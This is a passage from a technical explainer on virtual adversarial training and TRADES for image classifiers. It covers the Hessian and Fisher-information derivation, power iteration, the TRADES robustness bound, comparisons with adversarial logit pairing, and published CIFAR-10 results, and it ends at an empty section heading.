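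Miyato and colleagues therefore used the next term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how the divergence curves upwards from its minimum:

KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x + r) ) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to r, taken at r = 0. It has one row and one column for each number in the input. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its H is 3,072 by 3,072.

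The eigenvectors of H are the directions that H stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. If r has components c₁, c₂, … along the eigenvectors, then

rᵀHr = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. The squares of the components add up to ‖r‖², which is at most ε². The sum is therefore largest when all of r lies along the first eigenvector, u. The best change is εu, and the estimated divergence is ½ε²λ₁.

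### H is the Fisher information

The entries of H have a simple form. Write p(y) for the probability of label y at the clean input, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input. Only the second part of the divergence depends on r, so

H = −Σ p(y) ∇² log p(y)

For each label, the rules for differentiating a logarithm give

∇² log p(y) = ∇²p(y)/p(y) − ∇log p(y) ∇log p(y)ᵀ

Multiplying by p(y) and summing over the labels turns the first part into Σ ∇²p(y). This is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and a constant has no derivatives. What remains is

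H = Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) ∇log p(y)ᵀ

Statisticians call this matrix the Fisher information and normally use it to measure how precisely observations can determine an unknown parameter. Here the parameter is the input, and the observations are labels drawn from the classifier's prediction. The first eigenvector is the direction in which a small change to the photograph would be easiest to detect from these labels.

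The order of the arguments therefore barely matters for small changes, because KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) have the same second-order term. In the running example, where the prediction moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the two values were 0.226 and 0.311. For a smaller move, to (0.89, 0.11), they are 0.000525 and 0.000540.

Most eigenvalues of H are zero. A classifier with ten labels contributes ten gradient vectors to the sum. Their sum weighted by p(y) is zero, so at most nine are linearly independent, and H has at most nine positive eigenvalues. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, at least 3,063 of the 3,072 eigenvalues are zero, and a tiny step in any of those directions has no effect on the prediction to this order.

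### Power iteration

Computing the eigenvectors of H exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the input's size, which means tens of billions of operations for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Miyato and colleagues avoided this with two standard numerical methods.

Power iteration finds the leading eigenvector u of H by starting with a random direction d, then repeatedly replacing d with Hd and rescaling it to length 1. Multiplying by H scales d's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue gradually dominates. The method fails only if the starting direction is exactly perpendicular to u, which almost never happens with a random start.

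The finite-difference method supplies Hd without ever computing H. Near r = 0 the gradient of the divergence is approximately Hr. At a tiny step r = ξd it is therefore ξHd, which points in the same direction as Hd. Miyato and colleagues used ξ = 10⁻⁶. The full procedure for one input is:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to r at r = ξd.
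3. Rescale that gradient to length 1 and make it the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a total of K rounds.
5. Set r* = εd and update the network to reduce the divergence at x + r*.

Each round requires one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that ordinary training uses to obtain gradients. With K = 1, VAT takes at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

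One round was enough in Miyato and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, where test errors were 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% for K = 1, 2 and 4. The divergence the search found rose sharply between K = 0, a purely random direction, and K = 1, then levelled off. They inferred that λ₁ is much larger than λ₂ in these networks, but warned that this might not hold for other data or models.

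The Fisher form of H suggests that a large gap between λ₁ and λ₂ isn't necessary. The first multiplication removes every component with a zero eigenvalue, which leaves d in a space of at most nine dimensions. If all nine positive eigenvalues were equal, every direction in that space would be equally good, and one round would reach the maximum exactly. With only two labels, H has a single positive eigenvalue, so one round always finds u or −u.

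### A worked case: two directions, one estimate

Suppose the cat and dog classifier is a logistic model. It computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, and this sum is the gap between the logits for "cat" and "dog". If w is the vector of weights and p is the probability of "cat", then H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ. Its leading eigenvector points along w, and the estimated maximum is the formula that Miyato and colleagues give for this model:

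½ p(1 − p) ε² ‖w‖²

Take p = 0.9, ‖w‖ = 3 and ε = 0.5. The estimate is ½ × 0.09 × 0.25 × 9 = 0.101 nats.

The exact value depends on the direction of the change. A change of length 0.5 along w raises or lowers the logit gap by 1.5 from its starting value of 2.20.

| Direction of the change | New logit gap | Perturbed prediction | Quadratic estimate | Exact KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the decision boundary | 0.70 | (0.668, 0.332) | 0.101 | 0.149 |
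| Away from the boundary | 3.70 | (0.976, 0.024) | 0.101 | 0.069 |

The quadratic form gives the same estimate for r and −r because r appears in it twice, so the signs cancel. The exact values differ because of the cubic term of the expansion, which the approximation leaves out. At a tenth of the radius, ε = 0.05, the cubic term is much smaller, and both exact values are within about 4% of the estimate.

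VAT picks between the two directions at random. In the logistic model, the first round of power iteration returns whichever of u and −u is closer to the random starting direction, so half of all searches end at a point where the divergence is 0.069, even though the ball contains a point where it is 0.149. Computing the divergence at both εu and −εu would show which is larger with little extra computation, but the published algorithm does not include that step. The omission is a minor problem for smoothing the classifier, since smaller weights reduce both divergences, but a serious one for finding adversarial examples, because a change that makes the classifier more confident in "cat" will never make it predict "dog".

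Uesato and colleagues suspected the same problem in longer searches. If a random starting point happens to raise the probability of the top label, following the gradient of the divergence raises it further. They instead treated the classifier's top label as the true label and ran an ordinary attack against it, which worked better in their experiments. They still used KL divergence as the loss when updating the network. The TRADES method, by contrast, searches by running PGD on the divergence itself from a random start.

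The factor p(1 − p) also determines which inputs the penalty affects most. With the same weights and radius, the estimate is 0.281 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. For small changes, points near the boundary therefore contribute most of the average penalty, as they did in the two-cluster demonstration. The classifier can also lower the penalty by becoming more confident, without making its logits less sensitive to the input.

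### Random changes against the worst change

Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with a version that skips power iteration and applies a random change of fixed length. The rest of the loss is the same, so the comparison shows how much power iteration helps.

In theory, a small random change to the input should move the prediction much less than the worst change of the same length. The expected divergence from a random change is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the number of input dimensions, while the divergence from the worst change is proportional to the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and because there are ten possible labels, at most nine eigenvalues are positive. A random change therefore produces, on average, at most 9/784 of the worst-case divergence, or about 1.1%.

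On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues allowed longer random changes (lengths from 5 to 15) than VAT changes (1 to 3), and chose the best length for each method on separate validation images. The table gives their test error rates; a dash means they reported no matching baseline.

| Data | Labelled images | No perturbation | Random changes | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
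| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST | 100 | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. The first row comes from a network with four hidden layers that received the pixels as a list, with no information about their arrangement. The last row compares the two methods on the same small convolutional network. All figures are averages over several runs with different random seeds.

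On fully labelled MNIST, training with random changes cut errors from 111 to 84 per 10,000 images, and VAT cut them to 64. Adversarial training with true labels and the same kind of ball made 71 errors, only seven more than VAT. So when every image has a label, most of VAT's advantage over random changes seems to come from searching for a bad direction, and little from using KL divergence in place of the label. VAT gains most when labels are scarce. With 100 labels on MNIST, the random method's error rate was five times VAT's and varied much more from run to run.

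VAT might do better than random changes because its search smooths the classifier where it most needs smoothing, or simply because it makes training less noisy, since random directions give a different update each time. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues found that the noise in the updates was up to three times as large with random changes. They then averaged nine random changes per update, which cuts the noise from the random directions by a factor of three, and gave the random method its best value of α. It still did worse than VAT with α = 1, so noise alone does not explain the difference.

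All these error rates are out of date. The networks were small even for their time, and in 2017 a much deeper network, DenseNet, had an error of 3.46% on fully labelled CIFAR-10. Comparisons between columns are still informative because each row uses the same network and data.

### How large the changes were

For small ε, the penalty is approximately ½αε² times the average λ₁, so doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling α. Miyato and colleagues therefore fixed α at 1 and tuned only ε.

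However, the best values of ε were not small. On CIFAR-10, the images perturbed at the best setting were, in the paper's words, "on the verge of total corruption". The quadratic estimate is unreliable at that size. VAT measures the curvature at the clean image, with a step of 10⁻⁶, and then takes a very long step in the direction it finds. The resulting change usually moves the prediction a lot, but there is no reason to expect it to produce the largest divergence in the ball.

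This also limits what we can conclude from VAT's original robustness test. Miyato and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with VAT and one without, generated perturbed images from each, and tested both networks on both sets. When the perturbations were small enough that a person could still recognise the picture, the VAT network made far fewer mistakes. But all the perturbed images came from the same approximate search that VAT uses in training. Success against the attack used in training is weak evidence of robustness, as Mądry and colleagues found with networks trained on one-step attacks.

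### VAT in later semi-supervised work

VAT held up fairly well in its original role for a few years. Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, compared several methods on one network architecture, using CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. The version of VAT they tested also rewards confident predictions by penalizing their entropy, which Miyato and colleagues had found helpful.

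| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.35% |
| Π-Model (consistency under random changes) | 16.24% |
| Mean Teacher (consistency with an averaged copy of the network) | 15.77% |
| Pseudo-Label (training on the network's own confident guesses) | 14.78% |
| VAT | 13.68% |
| Random image transformations with noise | 12.71% |
| Adversarial image transformations with noise | 11.26% |

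VAT had the lowest error of the four established methods, but even random transformations beat it here when they included shifts, rotations and stretches of the whole picture. On SVHN, VAT did better, with an error of 5.32% against 6.06% for random transformations. Searching for the worst-case perturbation therefore does not always make up for a poor choice of perturbation set.

Suzuki and Sato attribute the weakness to the use of a ball of radius ε around each picture. Two pictures of the same object can be much further apart than 2ε, and then the penalty doesn't connect their predictions. Enlarging the ball lets in changes that turn a picture of one class into a picture of another, and the penalty then pushes the classifier to make the same prediction for both. In their experiments, raising ε from 6 to 10 increased VAT's error from 13.68% to 14.31%, while increasing ε gradually to 10 during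 training lowered it to 13.26%. Lower errors than their best result on CIFAR-10 had already been reported for another method, MixMatch, although with a different training set-up. Miyato, Andrew Dai and Ian Goodfellow had also applied VAT to text in 2016.

Terjék (2019) tried to repeat the original result in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* but got a higher error. The larger of the original networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and the entropy penalty, had an error of 17.54%. Miyato and colleagues had reported 13.15% without data augmentation and 10.55% with it. Terjék kept the learning rate constant, while the original procedure lowered it, which may account for part of the gap.

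Terjék also placed VAT in a family of methods that limit a function's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. VAT corresponds to a target ratio of zero, checked only at a fixed distance from each training input. This correspondence is exact only if a true distance replaces KL divergence.

### VAT under multi-step attacks

Uesato and colleagues adapted VAT to test it as a defence. Power iteration suits an ℓ2 ball, but they wanted robustness in the ℓ∞ ball, so they replaced power iteration with a single gradient step of size ε. They compared this version with their own method, which has the same KL loss but searches for the perturbed image with ten steps of PGD.

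Both methods used 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10, or 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images from SVHN. Against a 20-step attack, the ten-step method's robust accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher than adapted VAT's on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points higher on SVHN. Uesato and colleagues concluded that robustness needs a stronger search during training than VAT's single step.

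The CIFAR-10 gap supports that conclusion, but the experiment did not test the original VAT algorithm, and the 20-step attack is far from the strongest available. On the best network that Uesato and colleagues trained, a stronger attack lowered robust accuracy from 63.65% to 56.30%. The ten-step method beat the baselines that used only labelled images by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on SVHN. Adapted VAT, with a single step, achieved about half of the first gain and most of the second.

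Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) reported less favourable results for VAT in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the CIFAR-10 training set and tried two adaptations of VAT, one with adversarial changes and one with random noise. Neither improved much on robust training with the labelled images alone. A method they call robust self-training was 3 to 6 points more accurate. It trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to guess labels for the rest, and then trains a robust classifier on all the images.

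Robust self-training also penalises the divergence between clean and perturbed predictions, so this result is not evidence against the KL penalty itself. The method adds a fixed guess at the label of each unlabelled image. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. With many unlabelled images, training against fixed guesses did better than matching the network's current predictions, and combining the two did better still.

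## TRADES: trading accuracy against stability

TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization) penalizes the divergence between clean and perturbed predictions, as VAT does, but it is designed to resist attackers and searches for the perturbed input with several steps of PGD. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it from an upper bound on robust error. A single weight, β, controls how much clean accuracy the classifier gives up for stability.

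### Natural error and boundary error

The derivation is for a binary classifier that computes a score f(x) and predicts the label, −1 or +1, with the same sign. If y is the true label, the product f(x)y is positive when the prediction is correct. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0.

Natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or one minus the clean accuracy. Robust error is the share of inputs for which some point in the perturbation set gets the wrong label. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary for an allowed change to flip the label. The three are related exactly:

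robust error = natural error + boundary error

Every input that counts towards robust error falls into one of two groups. If the classifier gets the input wrong without any change, it belongs to natural error. If the classifier gets it right, some allowed change must move the score across zero, and the input belongs to boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so natural error and boundary error add up to robust error.

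Accuracy and stability can conflict. Zhang and colleagues give an example, crediting Tsipras and colleagues with the first of this kind. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε, labeled alternately −1 and +1. Inputs are distributed uniformly over the interval, and an attacker may move each one by up to ε. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, reproduces the stripes exactly.

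| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always +1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the attacker can always make the Bayes-optimal classifier give the wrong answer. The constant classifier is right half the time, and the attacker can't change its answer.

No classifier can have a robust error below 50% here. We can pair each point x in a −1 stripe with x + ε, which has the label +1. To withstand every attack at x, the classifier must return −1 at every point within ε of x, including x + ε, where −1 is wrong. It therefore fails on at least one point of each pair.

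The conflict depends on the attacker's reach relative to the width of the stripes. If the stripes have width w and the attacker can move inputs by r, the Bayes-optimal classifier has a robust error of about 2r/w, as long as r is at most w/2. This is lower than the constant classifier's robust error whenever r is less than w/4. In the original example, the attacker can move an input to a point with a different true label. The example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they must conflict on photographs, where an imperceptible change rarely alters the true label.

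### The bound behind the method

The lecture *Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, 2025), by the paper's first author, gives the aim as minimising natural error plus robust error divided by a constant λ. Gradient methods cannot do this directly, because an error count stays constant as the parameters change until a predicted label changes, and then it jumps. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the counts with a surrogate loss φ, a smoother function of f(x)y that is large when f(x)y is negative. The logistic loss, log₂(1 + exp(−f(x)y)), is one example.

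The theory behind TRADES requires φ to be classification-calibrated. This means that wherever one label is more probable than the other, a score with the wrong sign must have a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. Suppose people call a photograph "cat" 90% of the time. Under the logistic loss, the best score that doesn't favour "cat" is zero, which corresponds to the prediction (0.5, 0.5). Its expected loss exceeds the minimum by the KL divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.368 nats or 0.531 bits. This is the same divergence to a tie that limited label changes earlier.

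A function ψ records this minimum extra loss for every possible lead θ of one label over the other. For the logistic loss, ψ(θ) is the extra loss, in bits, from giving both labels equal probability. For the hinge loss, max(1 − f(x)y, 0), it is θ. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe showed in 2006 that ψ relates loss to error, so that a classifier whose average loss is close to the minimum also has a natural error close to the minimum.

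Theorem 3.1 of the paper combines this result with the split of robust error:

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E[ max over x′ of φ( f(x)f(x′)/λ ) ]

R_rob(f) is the robust error of the classifier, and R*_nat is the lowest natural error any classifier can achieve. R_φ(f) is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and R*_φ is its lowest possible value. The inverse function ψ⁻¹ converts the excess loss into an upper bound on the excess natural error. The last term is evaluated at the point x′ in the perturbation set around each input whose score disagrees most with the clean score, and it does not use the label.

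The last term limits the boundary error. If x is near the boundary, some allowed x′ has a score that is zero or opposite in sign to x's, so f(x)f(x′) is zero or negative. The theorem requires φ(0) to be at least 1, and the losses that Zhang and colleagues list never fall as their argument decreases, so each input near the boundary adds at least 1 to the sum. No input adds less than 0, so the average is at least the share of inputs near the boundary. This is why the logistic loss has to use base-2 logarithms, which give φ(0) = 1, whereas natural logarithms give only 0.693.

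The theorem holds for every data distribution, every classifier and every positive λ, so it doesn't help in choosing λ. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight in the worst case, meaning that its two sides are nearly equal for some distribution, classifier and λ. Their proof uses a classifier that returns the same label everywhere and a λ so small that the last term almost vanishes. It shows that nobody can improve the first term in general, but it provides little information about how closely the last term tracks the boundary error of a useful classifier.

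They also tested the bound on two MNIST digits, with "1" as the negative class and "3" as the positive. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they described as very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

### Where the theory ends

For two labels, the theorem suggests minimising

E[ φ(f(x)y) + max over x′ of φ( f(x)f(x′)/λ ) ]

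Zhang and colleagues left out ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and relied on λ to make up for it. To handle more labels, they replaced φ with a loss between whole predictions and moved λ outside it. Writing β for 1/λ, p for the clean prediction and q for the perturbed one, the objective in most later descriptions is:

E[ CE(p, y) + β · max over x′ of KL(p‖q) ]

CE(p, y) is the usual cross-entropy with the correct label. The paper calls the extension to more than two labels a heuristic, and Theorem 3.1 does not cover it.

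Replacing the theorem's penalty with KL divergence matters even with two labels. The theorem's penalty is lower when the two scores agree in sign, and falls further as they grow in magnitude, so it rewards confidence as well as stability. KL divergence rewards only stability. A classifier that returns (0.6, 0.4) for every photograph has a KL penalty of zero, but its logistic penalty in the theorem, with λ = 1, is 0.886 bits. In the KL objective, only the clean cross-entropy term encourages confident answers.

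Zhang and colleagues wrote the second term as the cross-entropy between the two predictions, and the notes that Zhang, Yu and colleagues published with their code also give cross-entropy as the example, but implementations of the search use KL divergence. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), a guide to a library of attacks, describes the TRADES search as PGD on a KL loss, and the library's source code passes p and log q to a function that computes KL(p‖q). *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) and *SORA* (2026) put the clean prediction first in the training loss as well.

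Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by H(p), the entropy of the clean prediction. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) points out that the entropy of a label is constant, so in ordinary adversarial training the choice between the two losses makes no difference. In TRADES, p comes from the network, so H(p) changes during training. H(p) does not depend on x′, so the search for x′ is the same under either loss. But when the parameters are updated, a cross-entropy penalty also lowers H(p), which pushes the clean prediction towards certainty.

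That entropy term would allow a bound like the theorem's to hold. Suppose p gives "cat" the higher probability and q does not. The cross-entropy falls as q's probability of "cat" rises towards p's, so its smallest value without a "cat" majority is exactly 1 bit, at a tie. Every change of label therefore gives a cross-entropy of at least 1 bit, which makes the average worst-case cross-entropy an upper limit on the boundary error. The 1-bit minimum also holds for more than two labels. KL divergence has no such minimum. Moving from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) changes the label, but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. The KL version of TRADES therefore has no general bound of this kind, and the support for it is mainly experimental.

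Papers also disagree about the order of the arguments. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the TRADES penalty as KL(q‖p). Zhang and colleagues said that either order is possible. Part of the confusion may come from PyTorch, whose KL function takes the second distribution as its first argument.

### The algorithm

For each batch of training images, TRADES does the following:

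1. Copy each image x and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is the starting point x′.
2. Run K steps of PGD from x′, following the gradient of the penalty instead of the gradient of the loss on the label.
3. Update the network to reduce the clean cross-entropy plus β times the penalty at x′.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used a radius of 0.031 (about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale), a step size of 0.007 and K = 10 steps. A pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge of the ball in five steps.

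The noise in step 1 is only about a quarter of one intensity level, but without it the search would never move the image, because the gradient of the penalty is zero at the clean image, as in VAT. The penalty would then stay at zero throughout training.

The noise serves the same purpose as VAT's tiny first displacement, so the first step of the search resembles one round of power iteration, except that it takes the sign of the gradient at each pixel. The gradient is very small this close to x, but taking the sign discards its size, so the image still moves by a full step of 0.007. VAT then moves directly to the edge of its ball, whereas TRADES computes a new gradient at each step and can keep increasing the divergence where the quadratic approximation no longer holds.

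Like VAT, TRADES can end up searching in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in its original label, and the algorithm doesn't try a second starting point.

In step 3, unlike VAT, TRADES lets the penalty change both predictions. The next section explains the effects. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* found that the clean cross-entropy dominates the first epochs (passes through the training data), so the penalty has little influence early in training. This is expected, because an untrained network returns similar predictions for most inputs.

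The search takes a lot of computation because each of the ten steps needs a backward pass. Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training in general takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

### TRADES and ordinary adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training searches for the perturbation that gives the highest loss on the correct label. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes TRADES as searching instead for the one that most changes the predicted distribution, whether or not it makes the answer worse. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) notes that TRADES also updates the network on both the original and perturbed images, while ordinary adversarial training uses only the perturbed ones.

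If the photograph in the running example is a cat, ordinary adversarial training assigns the perturbed version a loss of 0.511. The TRADES loss is 0.105 + β × 0.226, which is 0.331 for β = 1 and 1.461 for β = 6. Ordinary adversarial training has no weight like β, so it has no direct way to trade a little stability for a little more accuracy. Zhang and colleagues argued that the loss in ordinary adversarial training may also be a loose upper bound on robust error for complex data.

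TRADES was compared with three earlier penalties on CIFAR-10, using the same 34-layer wide residual network (WRN-34-10), batch size and learning rate for all four. Robust accuracy was measured under a 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack.

| Method | What the penalty measures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues (2016) | Change in prediction under random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
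| Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) | Gradient of the loss with respect to the image | 95.34% | 0% |
| Kurakin and colleagues (2017), with a PGD search | Loss on the correct label at x′ | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | Change in prediction at x′ | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | Change in prediction at x′ | 84.92% | 56.61% |

The first row shows that stability under random noise gives almost no protection against an attacker. The method in the third row is the most useful comparison. Like TRADES, it combines a clean loss with a ten-step search, but it pulls the perturbed prediction towards the label instead of the clean prediction. TRADES with β = 6 had nearly the same clean accuracy and a robust accuracy almost 11 points higher. Part of the gain could still come from the choice of β or from the search, which differed because each method used the loss in its own penalty to find x′.

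### Adversarial logit pairing

The method most similar to TRADES appeared a year earlier, in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). It trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images and penalizes the difference between the logits of each clean image and those of its adversarial version. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the paper reported a robust accuracy of 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for the same training without the penalty. The attacks were targeted, meaning each tried to produce a particular wrong label, and ran for at most ten steps with a radius of 16/255.

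The result did not hold under stronger attacks. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released ImageNet model with up to 1,000 steps and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Accuracy fell to 0.1% when the attack could produce any wrong label instead of a particular one. Kannan and colleagues told them that the published figures came from other, unreleased models, so this was not an exact retest of the 27.9%.

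Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own models and attacked them from many random starting points. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 16, logit pairing raised robust accuracy from 7.3% to 10.5% when half the training images were adversarial, but lowered it from 6.7% to 6.4% when all of them were. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, adding logit pairing to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Two variants that save computation by skipping adversarial images did far worse. One, which penalises large logits, had 70.6% robust accuracy on MNIST under a standard attack and 5.0% under an attack with 10,000 restarts and larger steps.

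Engstrom and colleagues gave several possible reasons for logit pairing's weakness. Its loss includes clean images, so training no longer minimises the worst-case loss. Its ImageNet training used targeted attacks, which do not maximise the loss. The penalty also sometimes made the loss surface bumpier, so attacks needed more steps but still succeeded. TRADES also includes clean images in its loss and has held up much better, so including them cannot alone explain the failure.

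TRADES differs from logit pairing in both the search and the penalty. Logit pairing searches for an x′ that maximises the loss on a label, whereas TRADES searches for one that maximises the same divergence it then penalises. Logit pairing also penalises changes in raw scores, which can be a poor guide to changes in probability. Suppose the gap between the logits for "cat" and "dog" rises by 3. If the gap starts at zero, the prediction moves from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.95, 0.05), a KL divergence of 0.855. If it starts at 7, "cat" already has a probability of 0.999, and the divergence is only 0.002. The squared change in the gap is 9 in both cases. Adding a constant to every logit for x′ also changes the logit pairing penalty without changing the prediction.

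Zhang and colleagues stressed that their penalty uses a classification-calibrated loss, while logit pairing uses a squared distance with no theoretical guarantee. This contrast is weaker for the KL version of TRADES, which also lacks the guarantee. None of these experiments changed the penalty while keeping the search for adversarial examples fixed, so they do not show how much of TRADES's advantage comes from KL divergence itself.

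### What β controls

Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β from 0.1 to 5. The table shows results for six of them. Robust accuracy is again the accuracy under 20-step PGD, and boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
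| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As β rose from 0.1 to 5, natural error rose by 9.6 points and boundary error fell by 33.7, so robust accuracy improved by 24.1. Most of this improvement came from raising β from 0.1 to 1, which added 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3. Raising β from 1 to 5 added only 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3. The last increase, from 4 to 5, added 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2.

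Robust accuracy must eventually fall if β keeps growing. A classifier that gives all ten classes the same probability has a KL penalty of zero and a clean loss of log 10, so its total loss is 2.303 for every β. If a useful network has a clean loss of 0.5 and an average divergence of 0.1, its total loss is higher than the useless classifier's once β is above about 18. The useless classifier is another form of the constant classifier in the striped example. The experiment stopped well before β reached that point.

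The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the data. On MNIST, increasing β over the same range raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. Zhang and colleagues thought this was probably because digits are easier to classify. They recommended values of β between 1 and 10 and used 1 and 6 in their main experiments. *SORA* still used 6 for CIFAR-10 in 2026.

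### The 2019 results and later attacks

In the main CIFAR-10 result from 2019, a WRN-34-10 trained using TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The paper's figures for ordinary adversarial training were 87.30% and 47.04%. By these numbers, TRADES had a natural error 2.4 points higher and a boundary error 12.0 points lower.

Those two networks came from different research groups, but Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary adversarial training themselves on the same architecture, and got 85.49% clean accuracy and 47.66% robust accuracy. TRADES's robust accuracy was about nine points higher, at nearly the same clean accuracy. With β = 1, TRADES was slightly better than ordinary adversarial training on both measures.

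The tests with transferred attacks are less informative. Zhang and colleagues used an undefended network to perturb CIFAR-10 images, then tested the defended networks on them. TRADES with β = 1 classified 87.60% correctly, compared with 84.39% for their version of ordinary adversarial training. But TRADES was also more accurate on clean images, and the attack lowered each network's accuracy by only about one point.

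A method based on TRADES also won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where contestants attacked one another's classifiers on Tiny ImageNet. The average change needed to make the winning model misclassify an image was the largest among 1,995 submissions, 11.41% larger than the runner-up's.

Zhang and colleagues released the β = 6 network and invited others to attack it. Their notes record how its robust accuracy fell:

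| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One gradient step | 61.06% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| FAB, a search for the smallest change that flips the label (June 2019) | 53.44% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |
| EWR-PGD, the strongest attack listed (December 2020) | 52.92% |

Running PGD for fifty times as many steps lowered TRADES's accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points, but switching to AutoAttack lowered it by 3.5. The 2019 result was therefore somewhat too high, which more PGD steps would not have revealed. AutoAttack also lowered the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training by 3.0 points, so TRADES's lead shrank only from 9.6 points to 9.0. Later networks have surpassed these accuracies. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines the falsely high accuracy measurements that some TRADES training runs produce.

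## How the loss pulls on the clean and the perturbed prediction

TRADES backpropagates through both predictions in KL(p‖q), while VAT treats the clean prediction p as a constant. The gradients of the penalty with respect to the clean and perturbed logits show the effect of this difference. Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient.

### The gradient on the perturbed logits

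Write z for the clean logits and z′ for the perturbed ones. Softmax gives log q(i) = z′ᵢ − log Σₖ exp(z′ₖ), so

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log p(i) − Σ p(i) z′ᵢ + log Σₖ exp(z′ₖ)

The first sum does not depend on z′. With respect to z′ⱼ, the second term has the derivative −p(j) and the third has the derivative q(j). Together they give

∂KL/∂z′ⱼ = q(j) − p(j)

In the running example, with p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.4), the gradient with respect to the perturbed logits is (−0.3, +0.3), so gradient descent raises the "cat" logit and lowers the "dog" logit.

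Ordinary adversarial training has a gradient of the same form, with the correct label in place of p. If the photograph is labelled "cat", that gradient is (−0.4, +0.4). It reaches zero only when q gives "cat" a probability of 1, whereas the KL gradient reaches zero when q matches p. Neither gradient can exceed 1 in size for any logit, however wrong the perturbed prediction is.

### The gradient on the clean logits

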